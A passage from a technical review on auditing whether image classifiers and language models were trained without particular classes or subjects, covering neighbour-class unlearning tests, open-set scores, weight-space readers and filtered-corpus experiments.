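Kodge and colleagues illustrate the question with a simple problem in which each example is a point with two coordinates. The four classes are clouds of points centred at $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. A small network trained on all four classes classified 95.60% of the test points correctly. Another, trained without the class centred at $(1,1)$, scored 97.33% on the other three.

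The second network still has to label points in the empty corner. An ideal classifier for the three remaining clouds gives each point the label of the nearest centre. The corner is equally close to the clouds at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so the classifier divides the missing class between them along the diagonal and gives almost none of it to the cloud at $(-1,-1)$. For a point $(x,y)$ in that corner, the odds of the cloud at $(1,-1)$ over the one at $(-1,1)$ are $e^{8(x-y)}$. When $x$ exceeds $y$ by half a unit, the odds are already about 55 to 1. By this calculation, the ideal classifier would assign at least 98% probability to a single label for about half the points of a class it had never seen. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a class, even when it has learned the others perfectly.

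Image classifiers behave in much the same way. A network that Kodge and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-10 without cats labelled many cats as dogs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained a ResNet-18 without automobiles, and it labelled most automobiles as trucks. In a plot of its features, the automobiles and trucks formed a single cluster. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. After retraining without dogs, it could label a dog as a cat or a cow rather than as background.

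One might guess that a dropped-class model simply gives the normal network's second choice. In symbols, the guess is that the other probabilities keep their proportions once the missing class $k$ is gone:

$$\tilde\sigma_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{1-\sigma_k}, \qquad j \neq k$$

If a normal network gives an automobile probabilities of 0.98 for "automobile", 0.012 for "truck" and 0.008 for everything else, the guess for a model trained without automobiles comes from rescaling the last two to sum to 1, which gives 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for everything else. Zhou and colleagues base their unlearning method, DELETE, on this assumption. But Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that real retrained networks favour similar classes much more strongly than this guess predicts. In normal training, the gradient from every photograph of an automobile pushes the "truck" logit down, most strongly when the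 network gives "truck" a high probability. A network trained without automobiles never receives that correction, which may explain the difference.

Their improved estimate multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the similarity $s_j$ between class $j$ and the missing class:

$$q_j = \frac{\tilde\sigma_j\,e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_{i\neq k}\tilde\sigma_i\,e^{\beta s_i}}$$

The similarity comes from the normal network's output rows. With $\beta = 0$ the estimate equals the simple guess, and larger values shift more probability to the most similar classes. This method predicts how a model trained without a class would label that class, and doesn't require training such a model.

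### A test based on the neighbouring class

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, his doctoral dissertation, turns this pattern into a test. Its purpose is to distinguish a network that never trained on a class from one that trained on it and was later altered. For automobiles in CIFAR-10, it works like this:

1. Train a few networks without automobiles.
2. In each network, look at one remaining output, such as "truck", and fit a simple classifier that uses this single logit to separate test photographs of trucks from those of the other remaining classes.
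3. Apply the classifier to photographs of automobiles and record the share that it accepts as trucks.
4. Repeat this for every remaining class. The class with the highest average share is the nearest neighbour of the missing class.
5. Fit the same kind of classifier to the neighbour's logit in the suspect network, and compare its share with that of the retrained networks.

In the paper with Wang and Sundaram, retrained networks classified 90.1% of automobiles as trucks, 74.6% of handwritten 8s as 3s, and 74.9% of CIFAR-100 beavers as shrews. The dissertation's figures are within a percentage point of these. The researchers then applied ten existing unlearning methods to a normal network. With all ten, the share of automobiles classified as trucks was lower than with retraining, by 13 to 84 percentage points.

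The usual way to check unlearning is a membership inference test, which predicts whether particular photographs were in the training set. The version compared here uses only the network's confidence in the deleted class. The table gives both tests' results for networks on CIFAR-10, averaged over all ten classes. The membership inference result is the percentage of deleted photographs classified as absent from the training set, and the neighbour test result is the share described above.

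| Network | Standard test | Neighbour test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 100 | 95.27 |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 96.53 | 84.78 |
| Random-label | 94.99 | 49.21 |
| Kodge and colleagues' method | 97.20 | 67.19 |
| SalUn | 96.33 | 9.62 |
| SCRUB | 85.01 | 10.24 |
| TREW | 97.65 | 95.82 |

SalUn is within four points of the retrained network on the standard test and 86 points away on the neighbour test. It stops the network from labelling automobiles correctly, but the network doesn't label them as trucks, as a network that had never learned the difference would. The neighbour test separates the two networks much more clearly than probes did for single classes in the previous section, where suppressed networks scored above retrained ones about as often as below. Here the outputs seem to reveal more about a network's history than a probe on its features does.

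However, the test needs labelled photographs of the missing class and at least one network retrained without it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that one is enough, and that an auditor can train it on separate data. The test also needs the logit of the neighbouring class, which a system that returns only labels doesn't provide. No single threshold would work for all classes, since the retrained networks' scores had a standard deviation of almost 11 points in the table's average. *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code* (2023) also reports that when a ResNet-18 was trained without two classes, its loss distributions differed slightly between the two. The right comparison is therefore with a network retrained without the same class.

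Anyone who knows about the test can also train a network to pass it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed the method in the last row of the table to do this. It fine-tunes the network to reproduce the estimate $q$ on the deleted photographs. In a separate experiment, where a retrained network scored 90.1%, the fine-tuned network scored 47.2% with $\beta=0$ (the simple guess about second choices), 82.1% with $\beta=10$ and 98.6% with $\beta=20$. With $\beta=20$, however, its accuracy on the other classes dropped from 94% to 78%.

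Even this method left traces that a more detailed test, U-LiRA, could find. U-LiRA compares the suspect network's output on each photograph with the outputs of several altered networks and several retrained ones. It distinguished networks altered with TREW from retrained networks 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for SCRUB was almost the same, 72%, although SCRUB was among the worst on the neighbour test. An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions about the same network depending on which aspect of its outputs they test.

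Making a network unlearn one class can also lower its accuracy on classes it tends to confuse with that one. Kodge and colleagues made two ImageNet networks unlearn the Tibetan terrier, then tested each network on the five classes it had most often confused with the terrier. For one network, these included the Shih Tzu and the Lhasa Apso. Average accuracy on these classes fell from 80.8% to 54.4% in a vision transformer and from 63.6% to 14.4% in VGG11, an older network. Overall accuracy on the remaining classes fell by only one to three points.

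A network that had never trained on Tibetan terriers should, if anything, be more accurate on similar breeds, because it cannot mistake a Shih Tzu for a Tibetan terrier. Unusually low accuracy on a group of similar classes might therefore suggest that someone had removed another similar class after training. This check needs no photographs of the missing class. But the evidence comes from one unlearning method and one deleted breed, and Kodge and colleagues were unable to retrain an ImageNet network for comparison.

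### Photographs that fit none of the labels

If the missing class has no output and the auditor has no labelled photographs of it, the task becomes open-set recognition, which means deciding whether an input belongs to any of the classes a network trained on. In the standard experiment, researchers drop some of a dataset's classes, train a network on the rest, and test whether a score can separate photographs of the dropped classes from new photographs of the classes it trained on.

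A simple score is the highest logit, $\max_j \ell_j$, where a low value marks the input as unfamiliar. This score retains information that the probabilities lose, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of 12, 4 and 3 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −4. The network gives its label a probability of 99.9% in both cases, but the evidence for that label is much weaker in the second.

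Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that this score rivalled much more elaborate methods once they had trained the classifier well. Networks that were more accurate on the familiar classes were also better at detecting photographs that belonged to none of them. The highest logit reached an AUROC of about 0.94 on CIFAR-10, with six familiar classes and four hidden ones, and about 0.83 on Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 familiar and 180 hidden.

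These figures are well above most of Denain and Steinhardt's for visualisations, but the experiments differ in ways that favour open-set recognition. Hiding 180 of 200 classes leaves many photographs that don't closely resemble anything in the 20 training classes, whereas the 999 ImageNet classes that remain when backpacks are removed include many similar objects. The highest logit indicates whether a photograph is unfamiliar to one network, while Denain and Steinhardt measured whether that network handled the photograph differently from normal networks. An open-set score needs no reference models, but it will also flag everything that ImageNet never covered and many poor photographs of familiar objects.

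The missing class is also hard to detect when it makes up only a small share of the photographs. Suppose the highest logit did achieve an AUROC of 0.83 for backpacks in ImageNet's validation set, and that the scores of backpacks and other photographs followed normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that flagged 5% of the other photographs would flag about 19 of the 50 backpacks along with 2,500 other photographs. The auditor would still have to notice that backpacks were more common than expected among the flagged photographs. Grouping these by similarity might help, provided that the groups did not come from the suspect network's own features, which might merge backpacks with other bags.

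Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that such scores work because an unfamiliar object activates the features learned for familiar classes less strongly, which lowers the logits. On this account, the network doesn't detect anything new in the object. If they are right, the score should fail when a photograph also contains something familiar. A bicycle with an unfamiliar backpack hanging from it could produce a high "bicycle" logit, and the score would miss the backpack.

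This account requires an unseen class to activate the learned features weakly, but the shared-features explanation requires the opposite. If features learned from purses and mailbags represent a backpack well, a backpack should activate them strongly and look familiar. The highest logit should therefore be worse at detecting a missing class when the remaining classes supply more of its features. Vaze and colleagues' results suggest that features were far from completely shared in their experiments, but those experiments hid between 40% and 90% of the classes. The neighbour test suggests that a single missing class with a close relative might be hard to detect, since nine in ten automobiles had a "truck" logit high enough to pass for a truck. Those automobiles could still have scored lower than most real trucks, so the result is inconclusive. Measuring the highest logit in Denain and Steinhardt's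 three dropped-class models would test this directly.

### When the missing images share a label with others

Outputs reveal least when the missing images belong to a subcategory of a broader label. Deleting every spaniel from a dataset with a single "dog" label leaves no unused output and no gap in the label list, because the remaining dogs still have that label.

The count of predictions might still change if the subcategory is a large part of its label. In the lamp experiment described in the first section, retraining without lamps cut the share of lamps given the right broad label by about 63 percentage points. CIFAR-20 has 500 test images for each broad label, and 100 of the images for this label are lamps, so the retrained network would use it correctly about 63 fewer times. An auditor with reference models for comparison might notice a drop of that size in a label that should get about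 500 predictions. A missing dog breed would be harder to notice. If ImageNet's 120 breeds all shared the label "dog", one breed would account for less than 1% of that label's images, and a network trained without it would probably still label most images of that breed as dogs.

Whether a network trained on broad labels classifies images of a missing class correctly should depend on whether the classes they most resemble are in the same broad category. The beavers described earlier were classified as shrews, but CIFAR-100 puts beavers with the aquatic mammals and shrews with the small mammals. A network trained on the broad labels without any beavers might well label a beaver as a small mammal. A leopard shares its category with lions and tigers, so a network trained without leopards would be much more likely to label one correctly. This reasoning assumes that networks trained on broad and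 narrow labels treat the same classes as similar, which may not be true, but it fits the result for rockets in the first section.

An open-set score could in principle detect a missing subcategory even when the network labels the image correctly, because the highest logit might be lower for an unfamiliar kind of dog. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, it usually wouldn't be much lower, since a spaniel has nearly all the features that make other dogs look like dogs. The subcategories hardest to detect this way would then be the ones on which the network makes the fewest mistakes. The dangerous cases are images that look familiar enough to get a high logit but that the network mislabels. Finding them requires measuring accuracy on each subcategory, using test images that someone has sorted by subcategory.

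## Reading the training classes from a network's weights

Sorting test images by subcategory is slow, and the auditor needs to have the images. Someone with a copy of the network could examine its weights instead, which requires no images. But a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and nobody knows in advance what trace a missing class would leave in them. Researchers in a field called weight-space learning therefore train a second network, the reader, to predict a network's training classes from its weights. They train the reader on many networks whose training classes they know, then give it the weights of a new network.

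A reliable way to read the training classes from a network's weights would be useful because written records of them are often missing. Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025), in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, examined the descriptions of 1.2 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing trained networks. More than 30% of the models had no description, and another 28.9% had an empty one.

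### Shared and separate starting weights

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, found that a reader's success depends on the networks' starting weights. They picked 50 CIFAR-100 classes at random and trained two groups of 500 small ResNets, each network on a random 25 of the 50. In one group, every network started from the same weights, produced by a single pass of training on 25 other classes. In the other, each network started from its own random weights.

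A linear reader predicted which of the 50 classes each network had trained on. It was right 84.4% of the time for networks with a shared start and 50.2% of the time for those with separate starts, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the explanation is that a network's hidden units have no fixed order. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe this as the most studied redundancy in neural networks. Let $W_1$ be the weights leading into a layer, $W_2$ the weights leading out of it, and $P$ a matrix that reorders its units. Then for any input $x$,

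$$W_2P^\top \max(0,\,PW_1x) = W_2\max(0,\,W_1x)$$

The reordered network has different weights in each position but gives exactly the same outputs. A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ possible orders, and the random starting weights determine which one a network has. A linear reader assigns a fixed importance to each position, so it works only if units in the same position have similar roles across networks, as they tend to when the networks start from the same weights.

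Horwitz and colleagues doubt that order is the only obstacle. They also trained several groups of networks, each from a different shared starting point, and tested the reader on networks from one group. Trained on 350 networks from that group alone, the reader was 84.4% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 75.2% when they added 350 networks from a second group, and to 72.4% with 1,400 networks from four groups, although the added networks had learned the same kind of task.

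The score of 50.2% for separately started networks comes from a linear reader that learned from a few hundred networks. A more powerful reader, or one designed to ignore the order of the units, might find a trace of their training classes.

### Reading one layer of a large network

For a more realistic test, Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned 4,000 larger networks, 1,000 from each of four pretrained ones. The pretrained networks were a ResNet-101 and three vision transformers: the supervised ViT (trained with labels), DINO, and MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs). Each copy trained on a random 50 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, so each of those classes made up 2% of its fine-tuning data. Settings such as the learning rate were also chosen at random. The researchers trained the reader on 70% of the networks and kept 20% for the final test.

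The simplest reader is linear. If $X$ is the matrix of weights in one layer, the score for class $k$ is

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} R_{ijk}X_{ij}$$

where $R$ holds the reader's own weights. A vision transformer of this size has many layers of 768 by 768 weights, so a linear reader of one such layer needs $768 \times 768 \times 100$, or about 59 million, weights. With only 700 networks to learn from, it can easily latch onto coincidences.

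ProbeX, the reader that Horwitz and colleagues designed, has 2.3 million weights. Its formula is

$$y = T\sum_{l=1}^{128} M_l\,\max\!\big(0,\,V^\top X u_l\big)$$

It works like this:

1. Multiply the layer's weights $X$ by an artificial input $u_l$, a list of 768 numbers, to get the layer's response to it.
2. Use the matrix $V$ to reduce the response to 128 numbers, and set any negative ones to zero.
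3. Multiply the result by a matrix $M_l$ specific to that input.
4. Repeat this for 128 artificial inputs and add up the results.
5. Use the matrix $T$ to turn the total into 100 scores, one for each class.

The reader learns the artificial inputs along with the matrices, so it can find inputs to which a network's responses depend on its training classes. The paper calls these inputs probes, but they are unrelated to the linear probes described earlier.

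Two later papers improved on ProbeX using the same collection of networks. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) used MVProbe, a reader that also sends artificial inputs through the layer in reverse and measures similarities between the layer's units. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reader, R-DSProbe, but subtracted a reference matrix from the weights before reading them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each paper reports for its own reader, with Horwitz and colleagues' linear reader for comparison.

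| Reader | ResNet-101 | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71.3 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 61.4 |
| ProbeX | 84.2 | 88.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| MVProbe | 92.2 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 78.3 |
| R-DSProbe | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

All four readers scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so each detected a trace of the training classes. For an average supervised ViT, ProbeX misclassified 11 or 12 of the 100 classes, and R-DSProbe misclassified three or four.

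The best readers appear to have used hidden layers, which makes these results more interesting than if they had used the output layer, where a missing class might leave an obvious mark. Horwitz and colleagues trained a reader on each layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of networks. They don't say whether they tried the output layer, but the size of their linear readers indicates that they didn't choose it. The linear reader for the vision transformers had 59 million weights, which matches a hidden layer of 768 by 768. An output layer with 50 rows would need only 3.8 million. The linear reader for the ResNet had 105 million weights, ten times as many as its output layer would need. Heo and colleagues also got their best results from hidden layers.

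In the ResNets, MVProbe's average accuracy rose from 55.9% on the early layers to 78.6% on the middle ones and 83.6% on the late ones. This fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that higher layers are more specialised for the classes a network trains on. In the vision transformers, the middle layers were the most informative.

A hidden layer can therefore reveal which classes a network was fine-tuned on, but the network may also have learned others earlier in training. One supervised ViT in ProbeX's *Model-J*, the published collection of these networks, has a card listing its 50 classes, which include lions and wolves but not leopards. However, the network began as a vision transformer that Google had trained on ImageNet, which includes leopards. A reader that correctly reported "no leopards" would be describing only the last two passes of training, after the network had already learned a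 good deal about leopards.

### Why a shared start makes classes readable

Shin and colleagues explain the effect of a shared start by splitting a fine-tuned layer into two parts,

$$X = X_0 + \Delta$$

where $X_0$ is the pretrained layer and $\Delta$ is everything that fine-tuning changed. When a reader compares two networks with the same start, $X_0$ cancels out and only the changes differ.

A simplified calculation shows how a class could leave a mark in $\Delta$. Early in fine-tuning, the weights are still close to $X_0$, so the change is roughly

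$$\Delta \approx -\eta\sum_{c \in S} g_c(X_0)$$

where $S$ is the set of training classes, $\eta$ sets the size of the steps and $g_c(X_0)$ is the gradient from the photographs of class $c$ at the starting weights. If a network trains without leopards, the leopard term is missing. That term is the same for every network with the same start, so a reader can learn what it looks like from many examples. With a different start, the gradient from leopards is different too. The approximation gets worse as training continues, and Shin and colleagues say that the behaviour of their method after long training is an open question.

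Their experiments support the explanation, at least for some networks. On the ResNets, the reader's accuracy was 91.1% with the raw weights and 91.2% when a random matrix of the same overall size as the pretrained layer was subtracted from them. Subtracting the pretrained layer raised accuracy to 96.8%, and subtracting a reference matrix that the reader adjusted during training raised it to 97.3%. But on DINO, subtracting the pretrained layer made no difference, and the learned reference added only about one percentage point.

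The reader doesn't need the original pretrained weights, because the average of many networks fine-tuned from them is nearly as good a starting point for the reference. But the networks must be grouped by origin. Shin and colleagues pooled 2,988 vision transformers with three different origins, and a standard clustering method sorted them perfectly by their weights. When the researchers replaced 5% of each group's training networks with networks from other groups, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points.

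Many networks start from the same model. Horwitz and colleagues looked at about 250,000 models on Hugging Face that named the model they came from, and 20 families accounted for half of them. Labelled examples are harder to find, because a reader needs hundreds of networks from the same family whose training classes are recorded. Many models lack these descriptions, so an auditor would probably have to train the networks specially, as Horwitz and colleagues did.

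### When only one class is missing

All of these readers were tested on networks that lacked half of the possible classes. Finding a single dropped class is much harder for an auditor, because many more classes are present and any of them could be wrongly flagged as missing.

Suppose a network trained on 99 of 100 classes, and the reader is right 88.5% of the time about present and absent classes alike. It calls the missing class absent with probability 0.885. But it also calls 11.5% of the other 99 classes absent, which is about 11.4 classes. The share of its "absent" answers that are correct is therefore

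$$\frac{0.885}{0.885 + 99 \times 0.115} \approx 0.07$$

The auditor would get a list of about 12 supposedly missing classes, each with a 7% chance of actually being missing. At the 96.5% accuracy that R-DSProbe achieved on the same type of network, that chance rises to about 22%. The reader would need 99% accuracy for half of its "absent" answers to be correct, or 99.9% if one class out of 1,000 were missing.

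The auditor could do better by ranking the classes by score. If the scores of present and absent classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, a reader with 88.5% accuracy would rank the one missing class first a little less than half the time, and one with 96.5% accuracy would do so about 85% of the time. Some class ranks first even when none is missing, so the auditor would also need to know how extreme the top score usually is in networks trained on every class.

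Both calculations assume that the reader would be as accurate on these networks as on those it was tested on, which is doubtful. It was trained on networks missing half the classes, so a network with 99 classes would be unlike any it had seen. Each class would also make up about 1% of the fine-tuning data instead of 2%, which would probably weaken its effect on the weights. And if leopards were missing, lions and tigers would nearly always still be in the training set, and their photographs might change the weights in much the same way. Fine-tuning a few hundred networks on 99 classes each would show how much these differences reduce the reader's accuracy.

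Identifying the only class in a network's fine-tuning data is much easier than detecting a dropped class, because that one class accounts for the entire change in the weights. Dropping a class removes only one small contribution among many. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned 5,000 copies of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, each on five to ten photographs from one of 200 ImageNet classes. ProbeX identified the right class from the weights of 97.3% of the test copies. For classes absent from ProbeX's own training data, it still identified the right one among 30 candidates 89.8% of the time.

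In preliminary experiments, the ability to name new classes didn't carry over to the classifiers. An auditor would therefore need labelled networks trained with and without backpacks to test whether a classifier had trained on them, and would have to suspect beforehand that backpacks had been dropped.

### Networks with different starting weights

ProbeX can't read a network from a new family until someone trains a reader for that family. Shin and colleagues made this easier by sharing most of one reader among all four families, which reduced average accuracy only from 89.1% to 87.6%. But each family still needed its own reference matrix and labelled networks, so the method doesn't help with a network that started from unique random weights. Denain and Steinhardt's reference models differed in their random seeds, and their dropped-class models would presumably pose the same problem.

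A reader that ignores the order of hidden units might do better. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) treat a network as a graph of connected units, so reordering the units doesn't change the reader's output. Their design handles networks with up to 86 million weights, about the size of the vision transformers above. They used it to predict how well networks generalise and to detect backdoors, among other tasks, but not to identify training classes. Horwitz and colleagues had tried an earlier reader of this type on their classifiers, but they cut the reader down to a single layer to fit it in memory, and its results were close to chance.

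Another option is to look at the network's first and last layers, because inputs and outputs keep their places whatever the starting weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tried this with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which had to name the Atari game a network had learned to play. Claude received the weights and a description of the inputs and outputs, but no labelled networks to learn from. It named Pong and Freeway correctly in all five runs and Breakout in four of five, but didn't reliably identify the fourth game. Breakout was also its most common answer overall, so the Breakout result is weaker evidence that it recognised the game. In its correct answers, Claude relied on which actions the output layer separated and which parts of the console's memory had unusually large weights in the first layer.

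This experiment is small, with only one network per game, and a similar one failed. *Mixed Signals* (2026) tested whether language models could tell from a network's weights what it had learned to do with brain or heart recordings. The best model scored 0.33, barely above its 0.29 on control networks that had never been trained on any task.

If a dropped class still has an output, the output layer's weights might reveal that the class was dropped, without a second network for comparison. As the previous section explained, each training step subtracts a multiple of the current photograph's features from that output's row of weights. A ResNet's features are never negative, so this subtraction never raises a weight. Weight decay also shrinks the row's initial positive weights. After training, the row should have almost no large positive weights, while a normal class's row needs some for the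 features that indicate the class.

If this is right, an auditor could find the missing class by looking for an output row with hardly any positive weights. The check would need no photographs, labelled networks or shared initialization. This is a derivation rather than an experimental result, but anyone could test it on Denain and Steinhardt's three dropped-class models, whose weights are public. The check wouldn't work if the developers had also removed the missing class's output, or if the missing images belonged to a subcategory of a broader label.

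Kahana and colleagues avoid the problem of starting weights altogether. Despite the phrase "from Weights" in their subtitle, their method, ProbeLog, is a behavioural test. It shows every network the same $n$ photographs and describes output $i$ of network $f$ by its responses:

$$\phi(f,i) = \big[f(x_1)_i,\; f(x_2)_i,\; \ldots,\; f(x_n)_i\big]$$

Two outputs that recognise dogs should both respond strongly to the photographs that contain dogs, however different the networks are inside. To search for a class by name, ProbeLog uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP scores the word "dog" against the same photographs, and ProbeLog puts these scores and the responses of real outputs on the same scale, then compares them. It uses only the photographs that match the word best, because a network's responses to unrelated images are less reliable.

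Kahana and colleagues tested this on 1,500 networks with more than 85,000 outputs in total. The networks had various architectures and pretrained starting weights, and each was trained on some of ImageNet's classes. Given a class name and 4,000 everyday photographs, the method ranked an output for that class first 43.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. On 71 real classifiers from Hugging Face, it did so 34.0% of the time.

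An auditor could use ProbeLog to check whether any output of a suspect network behaves like a backpack detector. The auditor wouldn't need labelled photographs of backpacks, but the general collection should include some pictures of them, since the method relies on the images that best match the word. The published scores measure how well ProbeLog finds a class that some network recognises. They don't measure how often it would detect that a class is missing, because a search always returns its closest match. For a network trained without backpacks, that might be the output for mailbags.

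## Language models trained without a construction or a subject

A language model has no output for a subject, whereas an image classifier can have an output for a class it never saw. The language model reads text and gives a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Its output layer has one row per token. Deleting every medical article from the training text should leave few rows without examples, because most words in medical articles also appear elsewhere. Counting unused outputs works well for a classifier but would therefore reveal little about a language model. A missing subject is more like a subcategory missing from a broad label.

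Researchers have removed grammatical constructions from training text to find out how models learn grammar, and have removed whole subjects to make models safer to release. Models performed much better without the constructions than without the subjects.

### A construction the model never saw

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", which puts a singular article before a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, searched a training corpus of 100 million tokens for this construction and found 2,448 examples, about 0.02% of all utterances. They deleted the examples, repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same, and trained small language models from scratch on the result.

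Their test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not appear in the training text. Each came with four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The researchers scored each version by how probable the model found the phrase $C$, compared with how common its words are:

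$$\text{SLOR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{preceding text})}{p_u(C)}$$

Here $p_m$ is the model's probability, $p_u$ is the probability from word frequencies alone, and $|C|$ is the length of the phrase. Dividing by $p_u$ keeps a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. The model passed an item if the correct version scored higher than all four faulty ones.

Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. To pass an item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four alternatives, which would happen 20% of the time if the five scores fell in random order. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses even though they all involve the same correct phrase. The 47% pass rate is well above both figures.

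The search for examples may have missed some, since it found 17 of 18 in a final check. To test whether a few missed examples could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald took the full corpus and replaced 300 of its 2,448 examples with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days". If 300 examples were enough to teach a construction, models trained on this altered corpus should have become better at the scrambled version and worse at the real one, but their scores hardly changed.

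Replacing all the examples with this scrambled version gave an even clearer result. The models passed 37% of the items for the scrambled construction they were trained on and about 43% for the real one, which they had not seen. Something else in the corpus must have favoured the real construction.

An auditor would find this gap hard to notice. A classifier trained without backpacks gets every backpack wrong, but a language model trained without "a beautiful five days" is still right 47% of the time. An auditor who saw only that score could easily take it for the score of a slightly weaker model. Scores on this test vary a good deal between models, and GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, which are much larger, scored 78% and 83%.

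### How related sentences supply the missing grammar

Research on language learning distinguishes direct from indirect evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) describes direct evidence as a form the learner has observed in use, and indirect evidence as other language from which the learner has to infer that the form is grammatical. "A beautiful five days" would be direct evidence for "a lovely six weeks". Indirect evidence might include "a few days", where a singular article also comes before a plural noun, or "five miles is a long way", where a plural measurement takes a singular verb.

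Misra and Mahowald tested these sources by deleting them along with the construction itself. Correct examples of the missing construction were 36.5% less likely on average under models trained without the 62,744 utterances that treat a measurement as a single thing. Deleting about nine times as many random utterances had much less effect, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the drop.

Deleting all 15,781 phrases such as "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they differ from the missing construction by only one word. This may be because "the" goes with plural nouns everywhere in English, so these phrases contain nothing unusual to learn from. The useful sentences were those that treat a plural as a unit, which is the odd part of the construction.

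Simple word frequencies also helped. In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" regardless of what the model has learned about measurements. When the researchers deleted enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an", scores for the construction fell sharply. But these frequencies can't be the whole explanation, because a model that predicts each word from only the three before it passed none of the items, even with the construction in its training text.

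A single rare construction might be an unusual case. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, ran a broader test with 15 filters, each of which removed a different kind of sentence from English Wikipedia. They cut every corpus to 2.4 million lines so that all models trained on nearly the same amount of text. They trained 160 models in total, using two architectures and five random seeds.

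One filter removed from the training text every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights doesn't appear". The verb has to agree with "sketch", although "lights" is closer. A model can still learn from sentences with simpler subjects that the verb agrees with the subject noun, and from phrases such as "she drew a sketch of lights" that "sketch" is the main noun. To test whether the models combined these two parts of the rule, Patil and colleagues compared the probabilities they gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. Removing the construction had little effect on the results for either LSTMs or transformers, the newer kind of network used in most current language models. The transformers predicted text better than the LSTMs but generalised no better to the missing constructions.

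The small effect in Patil and colleagues' experiment may be closer than it seems to the drop from 70% to 47% in Misra and Mahowald's. Patil and colleagues' test has two options per item, while Misra and Mahowald's requires four correct comparisons in a row. If the four were independent and equally hard, pass rates of 70% and 47% would correspond to about 91% and 83% accuracy on each comparison.

These results fit the shared-features explanation for images, since a language model can often handle a construction missing from its training data if other sentences supply its parts. Misra and Mahowald went further than the image experiments by also removing the sentences thought to supply those parts and measuring the drop in performance. An equivalent image experiment would drop backpacks from training, then backpacks and purses, then every kind of bag, with a control that removes an equal number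 of unrelated photographs.

Each such test requires training new models. Influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's prediction, require less compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies them to grammatical generalisation.

### Removing a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about a hazardous area of biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter deleted any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that total.

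Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model has learned. On a public test with four options per question, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options from the model and compared the probability it gave to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than unfiltered models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of other academic subjects, everyday reasoning and reading.

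Deleting whole documents removes a subject imprecisely, because a news story may contain one medical sentence and a medical article may contain many non-medical ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual medical tokens while trying to keep biology. By their classifier's count, only about 23% of the documents in their collection contained no medical tokens. A document-level filter flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

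The token filter had two versions. One left the medical tokens in the text but never trained the model to predict them. The other also replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never read them either. With both, the model could still learn from the rest of the document.

The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on questions from two medical licensing and entrance exams. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects far from medicine, though the token-filtered models scored slightly lower on biology. The token-filtered models also answered open questions about health correctly much less often, a drop the paper describes as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

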